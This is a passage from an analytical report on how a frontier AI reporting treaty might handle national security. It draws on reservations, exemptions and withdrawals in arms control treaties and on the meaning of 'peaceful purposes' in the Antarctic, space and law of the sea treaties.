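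For the other parties, the statute is in some ways worse than a reservation. A reservation gives them written notice at the outset, time to object, and often the same freedom in return. They learn of an implementing law only after the state has joined, and no treaty procedure requires them to accept or reject it. But they keep their legal claim, which a valid reservation would have removed. A president who refused an inspection would have to answer for the breach, which may discourage refusals.

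Defenders of the American provisions could point out that samples and inspections can reveal commercial secrets as well as military ones, and that the US constitution restricts searches of private property. But the convention had already dealt with part of this problem, because its rules on surprise inspections take account of a state's constitutional duties on property and searches. The other parties had agreed to that solution, which is narrower than a presidential power to refuse any inspection.

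Arms control specialists warned that other countries would copy the American exemptions, but formal opposition was weak. No party took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the Act. In the convention's first quarter-century, no party requested a surprise inspection of another, so nobody tested the refusal power where it would matter most. If governments say nothing about such a law, a state might later argue that years of tolerance had established an agreed reading of the treaty.

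Under an AI treaty, a legislature could likewise approve the reporting rule without any reservation and then pass an act forbidding officials to disclose classified training runs.

### What other treaties allow

Negotiators of later treaties have mostly copied the ban on reservations, but they have also left governments other ways to protect their security.

| Treaty | Are reservations allowed? | Where security concerns can enter instead |
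|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Not to the articles; to the annexes if compatible with object and purpose | Inspection rules that protect secrets; in practice, domestic law |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Not to the articles or the treaty's annexes; to the protocol and its annexes if compatible | Withdrawal, if extraordinary events jeopardise a state's supreme interests |
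| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Yes, if compatible | Reports "may exclude" national security information |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Not to the articles | Withdrawal on similar grounds, with twelve months' notice |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Only one, for federal states | Exclusions for national security and defence |

The test ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbid reservations to their articles, which contain the main duties, but allow limited reservations to the technical rules in their annexes. This design could suit AI. A treaty could put the duty to report every training run in an article and the contents of the report in an annex. A state could then seek a reservation about handing over training code, but not about disclosing that a run exists.

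A total ban on reservations cannot make reluctant states join a treaty. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban treaty, although its ban on reservations is hardly the main reason, since the treaty would require them to give up their arsenals. The landmine treaty also bans reservations, and several major military powers have stayed outside it. The Arms Trade Treaty is more permissive and lets states leave national security information out of their reports. Of the rules in the table, this is the closest to the AI reporting rule. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a defence ministry omit whatever its government regarded as national security information, without a reservation.

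Article 34 of the Council of Europe convention permits only one reservation, which lets a federal state adjust its obligations to the division of powers between its central government and its constituent states. The convention must still apply to the central government, so a state could not use this reservation to exempt its national defence ministry. No state needs a reservation for that purpose, because Article 3 already excludes defence for every party. The limit on reservations is therefore weak evidence of how strictly the convention treats armed forces.

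Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the convention's entry in the Dutch Treaty Database, lists declarations by the European Union, Norway and Ukraine, and no objections to them. Each had to declare how it would deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them directly, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. These declarations are not reservations, because the convention offers the choice. But the EU will carry out its international promise through a law that it can amend, as it did in 2026 when it postponed many of the Act's duties.

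### A defence reservation to the reporting rule

If the reporting treaty contains no article on reservations, a country might join it while stating that it will not report training runs conducted by or for its armed forces. This reservation fails the International Law Commission's test if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing.

Whether the reservation is valid depends largely on the treaty's purpose, which a tribunal would look for first in the title and preamble. If the purpose is early warning, the reservation should fail, because it removes an entire group of developers from the treaty's only duty. If the purpose is only to supervise commercial developers, the reservation would probably be valid.

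The reserving country's best argument is that reporting is only a way of checking up on states, and states have long made reservations to such provisions. In 2006 the International Court of Justice accepted Rwanda's reservation to Article IX of the Genocide Convention because it affected the Court's power to hear a case, not Rwanda's duties concerning genocide. In May 2025 a similar reservation by the United Arab Emirates led the Court to dismiss a case that Sudan brought against it. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* (2025) disputes a claim that such reservations have firmly established the Court's role as optional, and argues that judging their effect requires analysing state practice and Article IX's place in the convention.

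The argument is weaker for the reporting rule. A state that opts out of the Court's jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention still has a duty not to commit genocide, but if a treaty requires only reports, a state that exempts its military runs from reporting has no remaining duty for them. Under the Guide, a reservation to a monitoring provision is not in itself incompatible with the treaty, unless the provision is essential to the treaty's reason for existing.

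The answer would be less certain under a larger treaty that also limited training, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose. The country could say that it still accepted the limit for its armed forces and had only declined to report on them. That would be closer to the genocide cases, although the other parties would have little way to discover a breach. Under the Guide's test, I think a tribunal should reject the reservation here too only if the limit would not work without the reports.

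A country might instead agree to report the existence and size of each military run but withhold its code and data. This narrower reservation would probably be compatible with an early-warning treaty, because the other parties would still receive the warning. A vaguer one, such as *we will report subject to our national security laws*, is harder to defend, because the Guide requires wording clear enough for others to assess what the state has excluded.

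Even if the reservation is legally invalid, the country might still not report its military runs. Without a tribunal, each party would decide for itself whether the reservation was compatible with the treaty, as the International Court of Justice described in 1951, and the country's allies might be lenient. If a tribunal did strike out the reservation, the country could declare that it had never agreed to join without it. Reciprocity, the usual penalty, could also fail. When every state reports to one central body, the others cannot easily withhold their military reports from a single country, although the body could refuse to share those reports with it.

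There is still a case for allowing some reservations. Pellet argues that, if states apply the rules correctly, reservations do not threaten the consistency of human rights treaties and can help more states accept a treaty's core. The drafters of an AI treaty could forbid reservations to the duty to disclose a run but permit a specified reservation about the run's technical details. They could also make that reservation expire. Gaudreau describes a draft article for a protocol to the Geneva Conventions under which reservations would have lapsed after five years unless the state renewed them. The negotiators dropped the article and relied on the Vienna Convention's rules. A shorter period would make more sense for an AI treaty, because five years is a long time in AI.

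The treaty could require each state to submit its implementing laws before its membership took effect, to guard against a repeat of what the United States did in 1998. The other parties could then object to a secrecy statute while they still had leverage over the state.

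## What exemptions cost and buy: landmines and cluster munitions

Even if a treaty bans reservations, a government may refuse to join unless the text itself contains an exemption. Granting one may bring in a powerful state, but it weakens the rule because other parties can use the same exemption or demand their own. Negotiators of the 1997 landmine treaty refused to give the United States the exemption it wanted. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions included two clauses that American allies wanted. Both treaties have since lost members.

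### What the United States asked for in Oslo

The Ottawa Treaty, or Mine Ban Treaty, prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. Mines designed to destroy vehicles remain legal. Earlier talks at the UN had produced only modest limits because every state had to agree (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a complete ban.

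Negotiators settled the text of the landmine treaty in Oslo in September 1997. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, counted 90 full participants and 32 observers. China, Russia and India were not full participants. The United States announced only in August that it would take part, and it arrived with several demands.

| What the United States wanted | Its reason | What the treaty provides |
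|---|---|---|
| An exception for Korea, later replaced by a nine-year delay | 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers | No exception; four years to destroy stockpiles and ten to clear mined land |
| Permission for anti-tank systems that also scatter anti-personnel mines | The smaller mines stop soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines | A ban on the smaller mines; devices that stop people tampering with an anti-tank mine stay legal |
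| A right to withdraw if attacked | A country at war might need mines | Withdrawal on six months' notice, but not while the state is at war |

According to the Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank critical of the US position, the United States also wanted countries to be able to sign with reservations, and insisted it would sign only if the whole package was accepted.

The argument over anti-tank systems was about the definition of an "anti-handling device", which the treaty allowed. The White House fact sheet *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (1997) applied that term to the smaller, anti-personnel mines in these systems. One system the US government wanted to keep was GATOR, which aircraft had dropped in the 1991 Gulf War. American negotiators proposed that an anti-personnel mine should count as an anti-handling device if it lay "near" an anti-tank mine. Other delegates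 asked what "near" meant, and one told Velin that the proposal was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

The Americans did have a case. Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines*, complained that the treaty explicitly permitted other countries' anti-tank systems but not America's. The White House also said that its mines destroyed themselves within fifteen days, and that only one of 32,000 tested had done so late, by an hour. The Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL), a Quaker lobby group, disputes that record in *Understanding Landmines*, citing a finding by Congress's auditors that such mines failed in the Gulf War 150 times as often as the Pentagon had reported.

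### Why the other delegations refused

Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of the American demands. Most delegations, especially those from heavily mined countries, wanted an early ban with no exceptions. The conference could decide by a two-thirds majority. African states made up about a third of the participants, enough to block any concession, and the chairman never had to hold a vote.

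Delegates also told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, so weakening the text for the United States would bring in only the United States. Late in the talks, Canada's prime minister telephoned Clinton to explore dropping every American demand except a long delay. Campaigners and the strictest governments condemned the idea. Arms Control Today reported that Axworthy said afterwards that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

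On 17 September Eric Newsom, the head of the American delegation, announced that he had failed to find support, and the other delegates approved the text (RFE/RL 1997). That December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. It entered into force on 1 March 1999.

### How the states outside have behaved

The treaty has achieved a lot without the United States. According to Global Rift, 94 countries had finished destroying their stockpiles by 2026, more than 55 million mines in all. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, although researchers have since suspected or confirmed contamination in at least 65 states and other areas.

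For many years the United States also behaved much like a party to the treaty, at least outside Korea. It last used anti-personnel mines in 1991, stopped exporting them in 1992 and has not produced any since 1997, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, a country profile by researchers for the campaigns against both weapons. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports one isolated later use, in Afghanistan in 2002. The treaty cannot have caused the halt in exports or the end of large-scale use, because both came before it. At most, the stigma it attached to mines helped sustain that restraint.

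American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with almost every president. Clinton ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives by 2003, or by 2006 for Korea. In February 2004 the Bush administration abandoned the goal of joining the Mine Ban Treaty, and the United States became the first country to declare that it would never join, according to Human Rights Watch (2004). Obama renounced use of the mines outside Korea in 2014 and hoped to join eventually. Trump reversed that policy in January 2020, and Biden largely restored it in June 2022. In late 2024, however, Biden announced that the United States would give anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty and therefore barred from accepting them.

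The current policy is looser. The Department of War's (2025) memorandum of 2 December 2025, *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines*, removed all geographic limits and let senior commanders authorise mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. American forces may still use only mines designed to self-destruct within 30 days. FCNL puts the American stockpile at about three million mines.

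The disputed anti-tank system, GATOR, reappeared in March 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) describes photographs of its anti-vehicle mines close to Iranian villages. Anti-vehicle mines are legal under the treaty, but GATOR can also scatter anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch asked whether it had done so in Iran, and nobody has established the answer.

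Other states outside the treaty have used mines more freely, especially in war. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine, and Myanmar's army and its opponents have used so many that the country recorded 1,891 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, the most of any country. The campaign's latest annual survey, described in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), also found new use by North Korea and Iran. In 2023 Russia became the first state to vote against the UN's yearly resolution supporting the treaty, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2024 Major Findings* (2024).

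For mines, refusing the exemptions still looks right, because the parties kept a simple rule and the United States observed most of it for about 25 years anyway. A nine-year delay would probably not have settled the question of Korea, since Obama and Biden were still keeping mines available there 17 and 25 years later. The exemption for mixed systems had no end date, and any other party could have relabelled its own mines in the same way. However, if the United States had joined, it could not have shipped mines to Ukraine or adopted the 2025 policy without breaking the treaty or first leaving it. This is also a single case, and nobody can know how a weaker treaty would have fared.

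### Two clauses that suited American allies

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many submunitions fail to explode and then lie on the ground like mines. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010. Like the landmine treaty, it binds each party "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapon, or to help anyone else do so.

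The first accommodation is in the definition. Under Article 2(2)(c), a weapon is not a cluster munition if it has all of these features:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target
- each can destroy itself electronically
- each can also deactivate itself electronically

Germany, France and Sweden were among the states that wanted the treaty to allow weapons of this kind. Their armies had, or their industries made, artillery shells that release two submunitions, each of which searches for a tank. The clause is a small scope exclusion that depends on the weapon's design rather than on who owns it or why. An engineer can count and weigh submunitions, but nobody could have measured "near" in the American proposal at Oslo. The clause's weakness is that it sets no maximum failure rate, so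 a shell could be designed with all five features and still leave live explosives in a field.

The second accommodation, Article 21, concerns joint operations. Several allies of the United States, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Japan, feared that their soldiers might break the law by serving beside American forces that still had cluster munitions. The landmine treaty has no such clause, so some of them had declared understandings that merely taking part in a joint operation would not count as assistance. Article 21(3) writes a similar protection into the cluster munitions convention by allowing parties to cooperate militarily with states outside it that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party".

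Article 21(4) limits this permission. A party still may not make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions, or expressly request their use where it alone controls the choice of weapon. Parties must also urge other states to join and do their best to discourage any use of the weapon. A Canadian officer could therefore serve in a coalition whose American aircraft carry cluster bombs, but could not request them for a strike if Canada alone controlled the choice of weapon.

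Parties disagree about the cases in between. For example, an officer might ask for air support without naming a weapon, knowing that the only aircraft nearby carry cluster bombs. Many parties hold that Article 21 allows cooperation in general but leaves the ban on assistance intact, so knowingly helping with a cluster attack remains unlawful. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have read Article 21 as overriding that ban during joint operations. In some circumstances, Canada's implementing law even lets Canadians serving with an ally's forces take part in activities that would otherwise be crimes.

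Transit and foreign stockpiles cause a similar dispute, because the convention does not mention either. It defines a transfer as both moving munitions across a border and handing over ownership and control. On a narrow reading, an ally that drives its own shells across a party's territory transfers nothing, and the party may let it pass. Many parties reply that allowing transit or storage is prohibited assistance. Norway and the United Kingdom had the United States remove its stocks from their territory, although the United Kingdom has also argued that the convention does not prohibit foreign stockpiles. The question became practical between July 2023 and October 2024, when the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

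The two clauses may have made it easier for countries such as Germany and the United Kingdom to join the convention, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined. The convention has 112 parties and the landmine treaty has 162, but this difference is weak evidence about the clauses' effect because the convention is younger and armies may value cluster munitions more.

Parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions have kept to its ban on use. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a statement on that year's review conference, found no confirmed use by any party since 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the convention, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Eighteen countries outside the convention make them or have not renounced making them.

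The United States has again shown partial restraint. When Human Rights Watch (2026) criticised American plans to buy more cluster munitions, the country had not used them in its own operations since 2009, a record the group linked to the stigma against them. Basmaci and Chappell report in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* that the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $829.1 million for a new cluster shell in September 2025. They point out that an American admiral had called Iran's cluster munitions "inherently indiscriminate".

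### Leaving before a war

Article 20 of each treaty sets nearly the same withdrawal rule. The departing state must notify the other parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. Its withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is in an armed conflict at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends. Lex International's *Lithuania's withdrawal from the CCM* (2024) notes that the cluster munitions treaty applies this condition to every kind of armed conflict.

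Lithuania was the first to use the rule. Its parliament voted 103 to 1, with four abstentions, to leave the cluster munitions treaty. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that such conventions matter only when all countries keep to them, as Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions* reported. In September 2024 the other parties asked Lithuania to reconsider, but it left on 6 March 2025, and at least 47 countries condemned the decision. No state had left a global humanitarian treaty before, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Vanuatu joined in September 2025, bringing the number of parties back to 112.

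Five countries near Russia then left the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025, citing the danger from Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, followed by Finland's in early 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again, and Poland has said it may need a million.

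The withdrawals were lawful, so the objections were political. At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, the remaining parties expressed "regret" and called the departures a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this response was too weak. Five states have left and Lebanon joined in 2026, so the treaty now has 162 parties, as MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) confirms.

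Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it told the other parties that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no suspension clause, but general treaty law allows suspension in narrow cases, such as a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. That argument is difficult here because the drafters plainly foresaw war. They wrote "never under any circumstances" and provided that a state at war could not complete its withdrawal until the war ended. At a meeting in Geneva that Ukraine did not attend, the parties affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". The campaign's researchers have since found that Ukraine is using anti-personnel mines.

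Ukraine is in the position that worried the Americans in Oslo, bound by a ban while an invader outside the treaty uses mines. Its foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of mines has given the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". The counterargument is that armies mostly use mines in wars, so a ban that lapsed in wartime would do little. Both points have force. The rule may also have had an unintended effect, since a government that expects an invasion has a reason to leave the treaty while it is still at peace, and five governments did.

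### What carries over to frontier AI

The argument that won in Oslo is weaker for AI. Mines do most of their harm where they lie, so clearing a minefield in Mozambique or Croatia protects people there whatever the United States and Russia do. The mine ban could therefore succeed even though the states planning to stay out held more than half the world's population, as The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines* noted in 1997. But companies in the United States and China train most frontier AI models. A reporting treaty with 160 parties might receive hardly any reports if neither country joined, and a dangerous model trained in one of them could harm people everywhere. A large majority of smaller states also could not outvote either country in the way the African delegations were ready to do in Oslo.

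So drafters of an AI treaty have reason to concede more to get the United States and China to join. But the exemption could also weaken the treaty more. The mines in Korea lay along one marked strip of land, so an exception for them could not have grown much. A government with an exemption for military training runs could move its most important projects into the defence ministry, and its rival would probably do the same.

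The doubt that delegates raised about China and Russia can serve as a test of whether an exemption would also bring in the main rivals of the state requesting it. At Oslo, the exemption would have added one signature. In AI, a substantial concession might be justified if it brought in both the United States and China. If it satisfied only Washington, Beijing could stay outside the treaty, and the United States could then see little value in its own commitment.

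Drafters should not count on stigma to restrain states that stay outside an AI treaty. Even the stigma against mines restrained the United States far more than it restrained Russia at war. Campaigners against mines could show people who had lost legs, and investigators recognised the GATOR mines in Iran from photographs. A secret training run produces no such images, and people harmed by a stolen or uncontrolled model might never learn where it came from. General-purpose models would also be harder to stigmatise than anti-personnel mines because they have millions of satisfied users. Particular acts, such as concealing a training run from the treaty body, might still attract some stigma if staff or satellite pictures exposed them.

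The cluster munitions treaty offers a more useful kind of exemption, based on measurable features. An AI treaty might, for instance, exclude any model trained only on radar signals, whether a ministry or a company trained it. This would exempt many military systems without a clause on defence. The definition would need more upkeep than the one for shells, because a developer can train a model further, while a shell keeps its design after it leaves the factory. Inspectors would also have to see some of the training data to check that a model met the definition.

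Drafters of an AI treaty could easily overlook a problem that arises under Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A party to an AI treaty might host a data centre where a state outside the treaty trains a military model, or supply the chips for it. Allies would want permission for joint military work, and would then argue about whether hosting counts as assistance, as they still argue about the transit of cluster munitions. Data centres take much longer to move than munitions, so the treaty should settle the question before anyone builds one.

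## What "peaceful purposes" has meant in Antarctica, space and the sea

Under the treaties on Antarctica, space and the oceans, the test is whether an activity is for "peaceful purposes". This is much vaguer than the exemption in the cluster munitions treaty, which an engineer could check by counting and weighing.

Governments have read "peaceful purposes" in two ways. The non-military reading rules out anything that serves a military end, including defence. The non-aggressive reading rules out only the threat or use of force that the United Nations Charter already forbids, so armed forces may patrol, exercise, gather intelligence and prepare to defend their country. A promise to use AI only for peaceful purposes could therefore bar defence ministries from using AI or hardly affect them, depending on the reading.

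### Soldiers but no bases in Antarctica

Twelve states signed *The Antarctic Treaty* in 1959, and it took effect on 23 June 1961. Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes only and prohibits "any measure of a military nature", such as building bases, holding manoeuvres or testing weapons. The words "inter alia" before these examples mean the list is incomplete, so a state cannot justify other military activity on the grounds that the treaty does not list it.

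This is the non-military reading, but the same article allows military personnel and equipment "for scientific research or for any other peaceful purpose". American military aircraft fly scientists and fuel to Antarctica, and the armed forces of Argentina and Chile run several research stations. Whether an activity is allowed depends on the task, so an air force crew may fly in a glaciologist but not practise landing troops.

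Article VII lets the states that take part in decisions under the treaty appoint observers to check compliance. These observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time. All stations must be open to them, and so must ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. Each party must also tell the others in advance about its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring. Observers who find soldiers at a station can therefore compare what they see with what the government announced.

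The strict rule has held for more than sixty years, mostly because governments gave up little by accepting it. Antarctica had few military uses, and no country had a major base there that it would have to close. Seven states claimed territory, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlapped, but the treaty froze these disputes. It also assured the United States and the Soviet Union that the other would not fortify the continent. Inspection was fairly easy, since there were few stations and artillery would be hard to hide on the ice.

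Hardly any of this is true of frontier AI. Armed forces already use the most capable models and expect to gain much from them, so a strict ban on military use would require them to give up something they value.

Even in Antarctica, some equipment is hard to classify as peaceful or military. Research stations have antennas that receive satellite data, some of which armed forces can also use. An inspector can examine an antenna without learning who uses the data. Inspectors would have the same problem with a general-purpose AI model.

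### A strict rule for the Moon and a loose one for orbit

The *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967 borrows much of this wording, but only for the Moon and other celestial bodies. Article IV requires states to use them "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests there. As in Antarctica, states may use military personnel for science, which covered the many Apollo astronauts who were serving officers.

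The drafters left out two parts of the Antarctic text, the general ban on military measures and the words "inter alia". A government could therefore argue that a military observation post on the Moon is lawful if it is not a "base" or "installation". Critics would reply that "exclusively" rules out any military purpose. No state has yet built anything there that would test these arguments.

Article IV bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit around the Earth. It does not prohibit spy satellites or even conventional weapons there. *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a US State Department account, accordingly describes the article as containing two separate restrictions.

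The United States and the Soviet Union had come to accept spy satellites in practice before they wrote the Outer Space Treaty. In 1960 the United States recovered its first satellite photographs of Soviet territory. The Soviet Union objected, and in 1962 it proposed a declaration that gathering intelligence from space was incompatible with humanity's aims there. The American delegation replied at the UN that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive, and that any space activity should be judged by whether it complied with the UN Charter, not by whether it was military. By then the Soviet Union had working spy satellites of its own, and in 1963 it dropped the objection. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, both countries promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which included the satellites they used to check compliance.

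The Soviet Union changed its position once it had the same technology, so a government that trails in military AI might favour the non-military reading only until it catches up.

Governments still disagree about what Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty allows. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. That April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that it should have covered all weapons in space. In 2025 the Trump administration announced Golden Dome, a missile defence system that would include interceptors in orbit. China objected that the plan violated the principle of peaceful use. Article IV bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction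 from orbit, so it does not cover the interceptors, which would not carry nuclear warheads. China's objection therefore depends on reading the treaty as imposing a wider duty than its text on orbit states.

### Navies on a peaceful ocean

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses the phrase most broadly. Article 88 reserves the high seas for peaceful purposes, and Article 141 opens the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction to use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". If "peaceful" meant "non-military", Article 88 would make every naval exercise on the high seas unlawful.

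Hardly any government reads it that way. Article 301, headed "Peaceful uses of the seas", requires states to refrain from any threat or use of force that is inconsistent with the UN Charter, which suggests that "peaceful" means non-aggressive throughout the convention. The convention also gives warships on the high seas complete immunity from other states' jurisdiction, which would make little sense if it barred them from being there. In a 1985 study, the UN Secretary-General concluded that the convention does not prohibit military activities that comply with the Charter. Some coastal states, including Brazil and India, maintain that foreign navies need their consent for exercises within 200 nautical miles of their shores, but this claim is limited to those waters.

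In 1969 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on all military use of the seabed. The United States refused, partly because it had laid listening devices there to track Soviet submarines. The two sides reached agreement once they set aside military use in general and listed the specific objects to ban. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 prohibits states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or structures designed to store, test or launch them, on the seabed beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. It allowed the listening devices to stay.

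### What tribunals count as a "military activity"

Tribunals have had to decide what "military" means, though they have seldom had to define "peaceful". The law of the sea convention lets states bring many disputes before a court or arbitral tribunal without the other side's agreement. Under Article 298, however, a state may declare in writing that it does not accept these procedures for "disputes concerning military activities". The declaration leaves the state's duties unchanged but prevents judges from ruling on whether its armed forces have broken them. This option helped persuade some governments to ratify the convention.

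China made such a declaration in 2006. It refused to take part when the Philippines brought a case about the South China Sea, and the tribunal had to decide for itself which complaints concerned military activities. In *The South China Sea Arbitration* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2016), the tribunal reached opposite conclusions about two reefs.

At Mischief Reef, China had built about 5.6 million square metres of new land by November 2015, with fortified seawalls and a cleared strip about 3,000 metres long. Since 1995 it had told the Philippines that its structures there sheltered fishermen. In 2015 a spokesperson said the construction would also meet the needs of "necessary military defense" but was mainly for civilian purposes, and President Xi said China did not intend to militarise the islands. The tribunal declined to call the work military when China itself had "consistently resisted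 such classifications". The opt-out for military activities therefore did not apply, and China lost because only the Philippines could authorise construction there.

At Second Thomas Shoal, Philippine troops were living on a naval ship that had been aground since 1999, and Chinese government vessels had tried at least twice to stop supplies and replacements from reaching them. The tribunal called this a "quintessentially military situation" and declined to rule. China had never invoked the opt-out in the case, but an opt-out applies automatically once a state has declared it.

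Holding a government to its own description of a project has some merit, since otherwise it could tell its neighbours that the project is civilian and tell the judges that it is military. But the description may be false or may stop being true. In 2022 the commander of American forces in the region said that China had fully armed Mischief Reef and at least two of the other artificial islands. The civilian label hurt China here because it allowed the tribunal to rule. Under an AI treaty that excluded military work, a government would instead gain by calling a project military. If a tribunal simply accepted that label, each state could decide how much of the treaty applied to it.

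Three years later, judges in another case gave the parties' labels less weight. On 25 November 2018, two Ukrainian artillery boats and a naval tug tried to pass through the Kerch Strait, between the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov. The Russian coast guard blocked them and held them near an anchorage for about eight hours. When they turned back, the coast guard chased them, fired on one and wounded three of its crew, then seized all three vessels and the 24 servicemen aboard. Kraska (2019), in *Did ITLOS Just Kill the Military Activities Exemption in Article 298?*, notes that a Russian naval corvette and a military aircraft were operating with the coast guard.

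Both countries had opted out of compulsory settlement of disputes about military activities, and each described the incident in the way that suited its case. Ukraine argued that Russia had been enforcing its domestic law, even though Ukrainian warships had come under fire. Russia argued that the incident was military while it was prosecuting the sailors for crossing its border illegally.

In the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Case Concerning the Detention of Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels* (2019), the judges held that whether an activity is military depends "primarily" on an "objective evaluation of the nature of the activities". Neither the type of ship nor the parties' own descriptions could settle the question alone. The judges gave weight to three circumstances: the dispute began over the right of passage, which belongs to all ships; Russia had refused passage by citing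 its navigation rules and a recent storm; and it had used force to stop vessels that were already leaving, firing warning shots first, as police at sea do. The judges provisionally concluded that this was law enforcement and ordered Russia to release the ships and crews. KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group, reported that each decision passed by 19 votes to 1, with only the Russian judge opposed.

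An arbitral tribunal then examined the opt-out more fully. According to the award, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration published in 2022, Russia argued that "military" means only "relating to the armed forces", and that one activity can be both military and law enforcement. It also warned that if only serious clashes counted as military, states would have a reason to escalate to stay out of court. Ukraine replied that on Russia's reading no tribunal could protect the immunity of warships, because every such dispute involves a warship. It cited a 2020 ruling in a related case, which noted that many states use their armed forces for disaster relief and evacuations.

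Transnational Dispute Management's *Dispute Concerning the Detention of Ukrainian Naval Vessels and Servicemen* (2022) summarises the tribunal's unanimous findings. The confrontation was a military activity until some point after the Ukrainian ships left the anchorage, but the events after their arrest were not. The change therefore came at some point during the chase.

This approach is more convincing than accepting a government's label, but it needs evidence. The two sides agreed on most of what happened in the strait, and the judges could follow the incident almost hour by hour. A secret training run would leave no such record. Delay is also as much of a problem here as in the trade disputes. Ukraine began the arbitration in April 2019, and the hearing on the merits was due in January 2026. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Postponement of Hearing on the Merits* (2026) announced a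 delay after an arbitrator withdrew due to ill health, and the court's case page still lists the case as pending.

### Warships in the High Seas Treaty

The High Seas Treaty, a 2023 agreement on protecting marine life beyond national waters, took effect in January 2026. It exempts navies without using the word "peaceful". Under Article 4, the treaty does not apply to any warship, military aircraft or naval auxiliary, whatever it is doing. Other government ships on non-commercial service are exempt from most of the treaty, but its rules on marine genetic resources, such as samples of deep-sea organisms, still apply to their non-military activities.

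An exemption for warships is easy to apply because the law of the sea defines them by mostly visible features. A warship must carry external marks of its nationality and have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Data centres have no such marks, and a single one can run computations for both a hospital and an army. If an AI treaty exempted "military data centres", a government could exempt a project by putting the building's lease in the military's name.

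Article 4 still requires each party to take measures to ensure that its exempt vessels act consistently with the agreement "so far as is reasonable and practicable", without impairing their operations. Drafters of an AI treaty could borrow this idea and require a defence ministry to test a model for dangerous abilities even if the treaty excused it from sharing the results. But each government decides what is practicable, and the others may never find out what it decided.

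### Four tests for "AI for peaceful purposes"

Suppose a treaty says that *the parties shall develop and use AI only for peaceful purposes*. The two readings would give these results for four kinds of military work.

| Activity | Non-military reading | Non-aggressive reading | Wording that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber defence:** an army uses a model to find and repair flaws in its own networks | Forbidden, because it serves a military end | Permitted | Allow work on a party's own networks, and state separately whether it may probe other people's |
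| **Satellite image analysis:** an air force uses a model to sort photographs | Permitted for mapping floods, forbidden for counting a rival's tanks | Permitted for both, unless the results guide an unlawful attack | List the permitted tasks, including checking that others keep the treaty |
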